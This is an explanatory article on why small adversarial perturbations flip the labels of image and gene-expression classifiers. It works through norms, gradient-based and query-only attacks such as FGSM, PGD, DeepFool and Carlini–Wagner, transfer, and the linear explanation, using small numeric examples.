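# Why small perturbations flip the labels of image and gene-expression classifiers

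## What image and gene-expression classifiers take in, and what counts as a small change

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. The numbers might be the pixels of a photograph and the label "panda", or the numbers might be the activity of every gene in a blood cell and the label "B cell". Modern classifiers learn this function from labelled examples, and good ones label most new examples of the same kind correctly. But for many of them, someone who knows the classifier, or can query it, can often compute a very small change to an input that flips the label, even where a person sees no difference. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example.

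Most research on these perturbations concerns images and neural networks, the layered functions with very many adjustable weights that dominate image classification. More than a decade of effort has not removed the weakness, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Gene-expression classifiers have been studied far less.

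### An image and a cell as lists of numbers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has a red, a green and a blue intensity at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier receives them as a vector, a list in fixed order, usually after preprocessing has rescaled each intensity from the 0–255 range of an image file to between 0 and 1. Papers on this subject often use smaller images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels (784 numbers), and CIFAR-10, which contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object (3,072 numbers). Each image is a point in a space with one axis for each entry in the vector, and a perturbation is a step from that point to another.

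A gene-expression profile is also a vector, with one number per gene. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, and a sequencing machine counts those copies, either for a whole tissue sample (bulk) or for each cell separately (single-cell). Single-cell sequencing produces a table of genes by cells. The *adverSCarial* paper (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit for attacking cell-type classifiers, puts the usual number of genes at about 20,000. But the settings of one of its classifiers imply roughly 13,700 genes for a set of 2,700 blood cells and nearly 33,000 for fetal kidney.

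Raw counts rarely go straight into the classifier, because the machine captures more molecules from some cells than from others. A common method is to divide each count by the total for its cell, multiply by 10,000, and take the natural logarithm of one plus the result. If 4 of the 5,000 molecules captured from a cell came from a certain gene, the scaled count is 8 and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20. A cell with 10,000 captured molecules, 8 of them from that gene, also gets 2.20, so the scaling has removed the difference in how many molecules were captured. The logarithm keeps a few very active genes from dominating the rest.

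### Scores, the decision boundary and four norms

For each possible label the classifier computes a score, and it returns the label with the highest one. Five numbers are enough to show the geometry. Take the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6) and two labels, A and B, with these scores:

- score of A = x1 + 2·x2 + x4 + x5
- score of B = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x5

A scores 2.5 and B scores 2.3, so the label is A and the margin, the lead of the winning score over the runner-up, is 0.2. For any input labelled A, the margin is A's formula minus B's, or −x1 + x2 − x3 + x4. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which this expression equals zero. Here the boundary is flat, so the straight-line distance to it is the margin divided by the length of the coefficient vector, 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The margin is not the same as this distance, since multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 2 but leaves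 the distance at 0.1. (Work on support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, uses "margin" for the smallest distance from the boundary to any training point.) A neural network's boundary bends, and no such formula gives the distance to it.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in four ways. L0 counts the entries that change, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest absolute change. All four are called norms, though L0 is not strictly one. The table applies them to three perturbations of the five-number input.

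| Perturbation | Scores of A and B | Label | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.06, −0.06, +0.06, −0.06, 0) | 2.38, 2.42 | B | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (0, −0.24, 0, 0, 0) | 2.02, 2.06 | B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (+0.06, +0.06, +0.06, +0.06, 0) | 2.74, 2.54 | A | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A change spread over four entries and one concentrated in a single entry are equally effective at flipping the label. An L-infinity budget of 0.1, which limits the change in each entry to 0.1, allows only the spread-out change, while an L0 budget of 1, which limits the number of changed entries to one, allows only the concentrated change. The perturbation in the bottom row is as large as the top one in every norm, but it does not change the margin because its signs do not match those of the coefficients.

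The choice of norm also affects which real images count as close. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared nearby MNIST digits of different classes with a "4" under uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which still looks like a 4. In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the clean one, while a real 4 and a real 9 are only 2.83 apart. L0 and L1 distances are also larger for the noisy copy than for digits of different classes. Only in L-infinity is the noisy copy nearer (0.3) than any real digit of another class (0.76 at the closest). The comparison favors L-infinity somewhat, since noise capped at each pixel is small in that norm by construction, but it helps explain why so many image experiments use it.

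### The discovery, 2013–2014

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a security paper presented at a conference in 2013 and posted as a preprint four years later, had already treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker makes the classifier's score for "malicious" as low as possible while staying within a set distance of the original. The paper's main target was a detector that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files, and adding five to ten keywords got almost any file past a linear version of it. As an illustration, the paper also altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it "7", although the image barely resembled a 7. The L1 limit for the digit was 5,000 grey levels, or 19.6 on the 0–1 scale, which was generous given that the nearest 7 and 9 in Goodfellow's later comparison are 19.9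 apart.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that much smaller changes can cause even far better classifiers to mislabel images. They picked a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that produced it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found one for every network and image they studied. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying photographs, labels a series of unrelated perturbed images "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two grey levels out of 255. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples".

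The most familiar example came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper moved every input value of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, choosing the directions with a one-step calculation that it named the fast gradient sign method. A change of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure.

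### Chosen changes, random noise and natural shifts

People use "robust" to mean tolerant of different kinds of change, and a classifier may tolerate one kind but not another. Szegedy and colleagues compared random changes with changes chosen to cause errors on MNIST. For a small network that made no errors on its training images, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. Even noise of 1.0, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, left about half the labels correct.

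*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness separately for adversarial perturbations and random noise. Adversarial robustness at an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the label, which is 0.1 in the five-number example. Robustness to random noise is the largest radius at which a perturbation in a random direction leaves the label unchanged with high probability, say 99%. Averaging either quantity over the data gives a single value for the classifier.

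Natural shifts such as blur, odd lighting or a new camera can alter most of an image, usually by more than any adversarial budget allows. Nobody chooses them with the classifier in mind. The counterpart in expression data is a batch effect, a systematic difference between laboratories, instruments or dates. In Goodfellow's example, which involved no adversarial perturbation or budget, a state-of-the-art vision model tagged a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag only as "material". After he blurred the photograph, the model did better, recognising it as "still life photography".

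Goodfellow nonetheless counts the apple as an adversarial example, because he searched for a scene that would fool the model. His preferred definition covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. If success were required, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. He acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and that most experiments use a narrower setup, in which the attacker adds a perturbation to a clean input and keeps its norm within a set limit. The distinction between adversarial and ordinary changes is even less clear in work on gene expression. Fievet and colleagues offer one set of tools for technical, biological and malicious variation, so an "attack" there may represent a hostile edit or an ordinary measurement error.

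### Wrong compared with what?

Even within the narrow game, researchers disagree about what counts as success. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by asking what the label of the perturbed input has to differ from:

- **Prediction change:** it differs from the label that the classifier gave the original input.
- **Error region:** it differs from the true label of the perturbed input, so the classifier is wrong about what is now in front of it.
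- **Corrupted instance:** it differs from the true label of the original input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original correctly and the perturbation did not change the true label. If a small edit can change the true label, the definitions can disagree. A perfect classifier has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two, it may look fragile because its label correctly changes when an edit crosses a real boundary between classes.

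Diochnos and colleagues showed how far the definitions can diverge in a setting simple enough for exact results. Inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. The true rule labels a string positive if 5 particular entries are all 1, while the learned rule requires those 5 entries and 95 others to be 1. Almost every random string is negative under the learned rule, and making it positive means changing about 50 zeros to ones, so the classifier looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But causing an error takes at most six flips, and usually two or three, because setting the 5 entries in the true rule to 1 makes the true label positive while the classifier still predicts negative.

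The difference between the three definitions seldom matters for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, since a panda with invisible noise added is still a panda. It is harder to check that a small change leaves a cell's type the same. Some genes help define a cell type, so if an attacker raises the expression of one of them, the altered profile may describe a different kind of cell, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

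### Why "imperceptible" does not carry over to genes

A person can judge whether a change to an image is small by looking at it. The file format also sets a minimum, since an 8-bit pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that a sensible classifier should not react when every change falls below that precision. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) points out that norms only approximate human perception. Goodfellow thinks the limit on perturbation size is there so that experimenters can assume the true label has not changed without paying someone to relabel every altered image. In his view, the limit should be as large as that assumption allows, whether or not the change is visible.

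People don't perceive a table of 20,000 decimals the way they perceive an image. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) applied one attack method to a photograph of a koala and to a medical record in a diabetes dataset. The photograph looked unchanged, but the changes to the record were obvious. In place of imperceptibility, they propose seven properties: a short distance from the original, few altered entries, a good fit with the overall data distribution, little change to entries that normally hardly vary, no change to fixed attributes such as age, no impossible values, and consistency between related entries. A norm budget covers at most the first two. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) illustrates what such a budget misses with the Adult census dataset, where records altered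 by the fast gradient sign method visibly move away from the distribution of the real ones.

Only part of this list suits gene expression. He and colleagues had in mind tables with a few columns of different kinds, whereas an expression profile is a very long row in which every entry has the same unit. Counting altered genes carries over easily, but their test of whether a perturbation fits the data does not. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales a perturbation by the way entries vary together, and computing it requires the inverse of a genes-by-genes covariance matrix. With 2,700 cells and 13,700 genes, that matrix has no inverse, so an analyst has to simplify it first, and the resulting distance depends on the simplification chosen.

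Counting molecules also creates gaps between the possible values. In the cell with 5,000 captured molecules, a gene with no copies has the value 0, a gene with a single copy has the value 1.10 (the logarithm of 3), and no value in between is possible. Adding 0.1 to a gene with no copies therefore produces a profile that no count from that cell could yield, even though the change is numerically small, while a jump of 1.10 may reflect one stray molecule. Biggio and colleagues had earlier faced a similar constraint with PDF files. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so they measured distance by the number of keywords added and advised choosing the measure to suit the application. He and colleagues found no standard distance measure for tabular data in general.

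### What test accuracy leaves out

A classifier can be accurate and still easy to fool because its accuracy is measured on a test set of examples it has not seen, drawn independently from the same source as the training data. Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier errs on inputs from that source, but an attacker constructs adversarial examples instead of drawing them from it. Moving each of a photograph's 150,528 values up or down by a fixed step alone gives 2 to the power 150,528 variants, all within the same L-infinity budget, and the test set contains essentially none of them.

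A larger test set would not necessarily reveal how easily a classifier's labels flip. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which each 5 by 5 pixel image has either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. Only ten such images exist, so a test can include them all. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with a threshold labels all ten correctly without using the direction of the line. Its boundary distance is 5a. With a at 0.001, lowering each pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.001 flips the label. Reducing a makes the classifier arbitrarily fragile while its accuracy stays at 100%. For 2 by 2 images, they built a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line. It also makes no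 errors, so test accuracy does not distinguish it from the linear kind, but flipping its label takes a change that visibly alters the line. Conversely, a classifier that gives every input the same label tolerates any perturbation but is useless.

Szegedy and colleagues could only guess why their test sets had missed adversarial inputs. They suggested that these inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image, much as a rational number lies near every point on the number line. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

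## How a label-flipping perturbation is found

Random sampling almost never turns up an adversarial input, but an attacker who knows the classifier can compute one with the tools that trained it. Training and attack both start from the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. (The probabilities come from the scores through a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.)

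An attack changes one input to raise the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed. The gradient, a list of slopes with one for each number in the input, gives the direction of the change. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute these slopes, works backwards from the loss through the network's layers. Training uses it to find how to change the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, but it can compute slopes for the pixels just as easily.

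Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two problems as one expression, in which x is an input, y its correct label and δ a perturbation within the budget:

minimise over the weights: the average over examples of [ the maximum over δ of loss(weights, x + δ, y) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation around it is adversarial training. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, so in practice attackers can't compute the maximum exactly and search for a good approximation. The expression describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead.

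### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, the one-step calculation behind the panda example, replaces the input x with

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

where sign turns each slope into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is zero). Every input value therefore moves by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

A classifier with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two labels is small enough to attack by hand:

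- score of A = 6·x1 + 2·x3
- score of B = 3·x2

The input (0.4, 0.7, 0.34) scores 3.08 for A and 2.10 for B, so the classifier correctly labels it A, with a margin of 0.98. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.727 and B 0.273, so the loss is 0.319. For two labels, the gradient of the loss is the coefficients of the margin, (6, −3, 2), multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong label. Here that is (−1.64, +0.82, −0.55), so the loss rises if x1 and x3 fall and x2 rises. Changing each value by ε = 0.1 in those directions gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.24). A now scores 2.28 and B scores 2.40, so the label changes to B, and the loss rises to 0.755.

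The slope for x3 is a third of the slope for x1, but both inputs move by 0.1. Under an L-infinity budget, moving one input less does not allow another to move more, so each input should move by the full 0.1. For a linear classifier with two labels, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on handwritten 3s and 7s, where a step of 0.25 per pixel raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

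The method is only approximate for a neural network, because the gradient describes the loss near the starting point and the step may end far from it. A longer step does not necessarily help. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32. A full-size step can also jump over a small region where the label would have changed.

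### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. Kurakin and colleagues had already split the single step into several smaller ones, and Mądry and colleagues made the repeated version, begun from random points, the main tool of their 2017 paper. With an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
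2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 each, with three random starts, which are typical settings for small pictures of clothing. Eight steps are enough to move a value across its whole allowed range, so the other twelve can be used to correct the direction. On the three-input classifier, PGD ends at the same point as the single step because the signs of the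 gradient never change.

PGD climbs to a nearby peak in the loss, so it could miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The final values were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where their search had not reached.

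### The shortest path to the boundary

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit. An attacker can instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. For a linear classifier and L2 length, the perturbation that reaches the boundary is found by dividing the margin by the squared length of the coefficient vector, then multiplying the vector by the negative of the result. In the three-input example, the margin is 0.98 and the squared length is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49. Since 0.98 / 49 = 0.02, the perturbation is −0.02 × (6, −3, 2). It moves the input exactly to the boundary, and any further movement in that direction gives label B.

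| Perturbation | Change | Scores of A and B | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 3.08, 2.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | 2.28, 2.40 | 0.173 | 0.10 |
| Smallest L2 change | (−0.12, +0.06, −0.04) | 2.28, 2.28 | 0.140 | 0.12 |
| Change to x1 alone | (−0.163, 0, 0) | 2.10, 2.10 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

The smallest L2 change moves each input in proportion to its slope, so x1 moves three times as far as x3. It is shorter than the fast gradient sign step, but it would exceed an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The sign step is longer partly because it overshoots the boundary, which an ε of 0.089 would have reached with an L2 length of 0.154.

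Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to networks by applying it repeatedly. DeepFool approximates each label's score by a linear function with the same value and slopes at the current point. It then computes the distance to the boundary with every rival label as if these functions were exact, and moves to the nearest boundary. Because the real boundary bends, the label may not have changed yet, so DeepFool repeats these steps from the new point. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. In their experiments this usually took fewer than three rounds, but the resulting perturbation is not guaranteed to be the shortest.

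On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method is not designed to keep L2 length small and was run with a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. On four smaller networks, its perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in L2 but only about 2 to 3 times as large in L-infinity.

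DeepFool is untargeted, so it moves the input toward whichever boundary seems nearest. *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that move the input toward one chosen label instead. These versions can get stuck where the boundary curves, and one remedy is to restart the search from the partly altered image.

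### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combined the two aims, a short perturbation and a chosen wrong label, in a single quantity to minimise:

(L2 length of δ)² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the target's score is at least as high. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the perturbation's length. In the three-input example with B as the target, f is the margin of A. If c is 0.02, the best perturbation goes only halfway to the boundary, leaving a margin of 0.49. If c is 0.04, it reaches the boundary and is the same as the one from the formula, (−0.12, +0.06, −0.04).

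On a network, if c is too large, the first steps mostly move the image towards the target label and do little to limit the perturbation's length, so the search often ends with a longer perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried 20 values of c for each image, narrowing in on the smallest that worked, and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They kept pixels in the valid range by writing each as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w.

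In a test on MNIST with random target labels, the search succeeded every time when f used raw scores, but only 44% of the time when it used softmax probabilities. When a network is confident, the target's probability is close to zero and barely changes as the input moves, so the search starts with a gradient close to zero. The raw scores still have a useful gradient there.

### Changing only a few inputs

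Under an L0 budget, the attacker has to choose which inputs to change as well as how far to move them. Trying every choice is easy with three inputs. In the example above, changing x1 alone works, but x2 alone would have to rise to 1.03 and x3 alone would have to fall to −0.15, both outside the valid range. An image has far too many combinations to try. The number of changed pixels also changes in whole steps, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

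The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early method that Carlini and Wagner summarise, uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that would most raise the target label's score while lowering the others. It changes that pair, then looks for the next. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack starts with all the pixels available to change and repeatedly excludes those that have little effect on the output. The one-pixel attack uses evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, to find a single pixel to change.

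Newer methods use PGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls Sparse-PGD the strongest attack for a fixed number of pixels when the attacker knows the network. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel an adjustable number that controls whether to change it, alternates between gradient steps on these numbers and on the pixel values, and draws a new selection of pixels when progress stalls.

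A sparse perturbation can still change many pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists the usual CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2, 24 in L1 and 360 in L0. The L0 budget of 360 colour values corresponds to 120 pixels, nearly 12% of the image.

### Attacks that use only the outputs

An attacker who cannot inspect the weights may still be able to submit inputs and read the scores. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one input value slightly and dividing the change in the score by the change in that value. In the example, raising x1 from 0.40 to 0.41 increases the margin from 0.98 to 1.04, so the slope is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. Each input value needs its own query, so estimating one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour photograph takes more than 150,000 queries.

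Square Attack and its sparse relative, Sparse-RS, use random search instead of estimating slopes. They try random changes and keep those that bring the classifier closer to an error. Another approach is to train a substitute network on the target classifier's outputs and attack the substitute, in the hope that the perturbation also works on the target.

Output-only searches also suit classifiers that have no useful gradient. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests such as "x1 is above 0.35". Its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. At x1 = 0.40, a finite difference with a step of 0.01 gives a slope of zero, but lowering x1 by 0.06 can change the vote. Fievet and colleagues point out that most classifiers for single-cell data use methods other than neural networks,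 random forests among them. One of their searches estimates slopes by finite differences with an adjustable step and leaves a gene unchanged if its estimated slope is zero.

### When a search fails

A failed attack may mean that no adversarial perturbation exists within the budget, or only that the search missed one. A search can end before it reaches the boundary if its steps are too few or too small, and steps that are too large bounce around a peak without settling. More steps and random starts help with these problems, but they do not fix a gradient that is flat or points the wrong way.

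Defensive distillation made label-flipping perturbations harder to find without removing them, so failed searches were misleading. This defence trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of the first, and it cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked networks defended in this way and succeeded on every image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that 7 of the 9 defences they examined from one conference relied on unusable gradients. Some contained operations with no gradient or an incorrect one, some made random choices when classifying, and some used computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues developed ways around all three problems.

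If a network resists perturbations computed on its own gradient better than those computed on another network's, the search on its own gradient must have missed perturbations that work. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could always use the ones from the other network. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes this pattern in networks trained on fast gradient sign examples. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient exposed the weakness.

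Faulty attack software can also make a classifier look robust. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that only a few consistently beat the rest. Implementation problems kept many from finding better perturbations or from running at all.

Researchers therefore combine several searches. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its networks with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the standard tool of RobustBench, a widely used benchmark. The set includes Square Attack and two versions of PGD, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The fast gradient sign method is still useful as a quick check, but Durgule notes that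 it underestimates how vulnerable a network is.

### Perturbations that work on other models and other images

Adversarial perturbations computed for one network often fool networks with different weights, which suggests that they don't just exploit accidents in one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations that made a linear MNIST classifier mislabel every training image, then gave the altered images to other classifiers. A second linear classifier, trained with a different setting, mislabelled 87.1% of them, and a network with two hidden layers mislabelled 35.9%. The second linear classifier mislabelled only 5% of images altered with Gaussian noise of the same average size. Perturbations computed for a network trained on one half of the data also fooled networks trained on the other half.

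This property, called transfer, varies widely. Perturbations from one of the two-layer networks fooled a slightly larger one on only 6.6% of images, while those from the larger network fooled the smaller on 20.3%. The search looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, so the altered images lay just across one network's boundary, and another network's boundary may be in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner could continue their attack past the boundary until the target label led by a chosen amount. Perturbations computed this way on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one.

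A single perturbation can also flip the labels of many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They started with a perturbation of all zeros and added it to each photograph in turn. If the label did not change, they used DeepFool to find the smallest further change that would flip it, added that change to the perturbation, and shrank the result if it exceeded the size limit. They went through the photographs repeatedly until the perturbation flipped enough labels.

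The finished patterns changed each pixel by at most 10 grey levels and changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks was tested. These percentages are rates of label change, which differ from error rates because some of the original labels were wrong. A pattern built from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs.

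The patterns also transferred between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%. Each network has many such patterns. Going through the same photographs in a different order produced patterns that pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1. On GoogLeNet, a universal pattern mostly pushed photographs of many different classes towards a few dominant labels, which emerged from the search without anyone choosing them.

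## Why many small changes add up when random noise cancels

The fast gradient sign method and random noise can change every pixel by the same amount and differ only in the signs of those changes, yet the noise hardly ever changes the label. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the signs matter so much because deep networks behave too much like linear functions, which add up a small contribution from every input. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' vulnerability on their extreme nonlinearity.

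### The linear explanation

For a linear classifier with two labels, a single score is enough: w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, which the classifier compares with a threshold. Adding a perturbation δ shifts this score by w·δ, whatever the input was. As in the three-input example, the most damaging perturbation within an L-infinity budget changes every entry by the full ε. If every sign matches that of the weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by the

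largest shift = ε · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wd|) = ε × the L1 norm of w

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

If coin tosses choose the signs, about half the products are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size is its standard deviation. Since the variances of independent terms add up, this is

typical random shift = ε · √(w1² + w2² + … + wd²) = ε × the L2 norm of w

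Suppose a classifier has d weights of equal size m and each input value changes by ε. If the signs of the changes are chosen so that they all push the score in the same direction, the score shifts by εmd. Random signs typically shift it by about εm√d, which is smaller by a factor of √d. That factor is about 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values, 141 for a profile of 20,000 genes, and 7 for a panel of 50 genes.

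Suppose a cell-type classifier uses 20,000 genes, each with a weight of size 0.01, and a perturbation can change each gene's expression by up to ε = 0.05. Each gene can then move the score by at most 0.0005. If the signs of the changes are chosen so that they all move the score in the same direction, the total shift is 20,000 × 0.0005 = 10, while random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.07. A random shift of 0.35 or more, five times the typical size, happens less than once in a million tries.

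An attacker can shift the score substantially by getting only 55% of the signs right. If 11,000 signs match the weights and 9,000 don't, the surplus of 2,000 shifts the score by 1, which is 14 times the typical random shift. This helps explain why a perturbation computed on one classifier can fool another whose weights are only loosely similar.

### When the weights are unequal or few

The advantage of chosen signs over random ones equals the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm. This ratio lies between 1 and √d, and is largest when the weights are equal in size. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8√d, or 113 for 20,000 genes. It falls much further when a few weights dominate. With a weight of 1 on 50 genes and 0.001 on the other 19,950, it is only 9.9, close to the 7 of a classifier that uses only 50 genes.

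A classifier with a low ratio can still be easy to fool. If a single gene decides the label, chosen and random signs move the score equally far, so any ε large enough for an attacker to flip the label is also large enough for random noise to flip it half the time.

The advantage over random noise also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is √d times as effective as a typical random one of the same length, however unequal the weights. For a classifier that uses 50 of 20,000 genes, the factor is still 141, because most of a random perturbation changes genes the classifier ignores.

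### From linear classifiers to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although neural networks are not linear, designers deliberately make them behave in very linear ways because this makes them easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks use S-shaped units that flatten at both ends, and designers tune these units to stay mostly in the straighter middle. If a network is close to linear around an input, a single step based on the slopes at that input should be enough to make the network misclassify it.

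On MNIST with an ε of 0.25, the one-step method produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear model and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.1. The two networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was about 97%, against 79.3% for the linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that radial basis function networks, which are strongly nonlinear, were less vulnerable, as their explanation predicts.

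These results show that the slopes at the starting point are still useful at the end of the step, but they don't show that the network is linear in between. A linear score would keep changing as the step got longer, but in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, the error rate hardly changed while ε grew sixteenfold.

### How much farther away the boundary is in a random direction

The factor of √d also applies to distances. Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that for any linear classifier, the tolerance for random noise is roughly √d times the distance to the boundary. At the 99% level, their lower bound is 0.31√d times that distance, or 15 times for 2,500 inputs and 43 times for 20,000 genes. The exact factor for a flat boundary and many inputs is about 0.43√d.

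Their measurements fit this closely. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, after scaling every image vector to length 1. The average boundary distance was 0.08 for the digits and 0.04 for the photographs, while the noise tolerance was 0.97 and 0.94, so random noise nearly as long as the image vector usually did not change the label. The ratios of noise tolerance to boundary distance are about 12 and 24, matching 0.43√d for 784 and 3,072 inputs. Quadratic and cubic classifiers, which have curved boundaries, had similar ratios.

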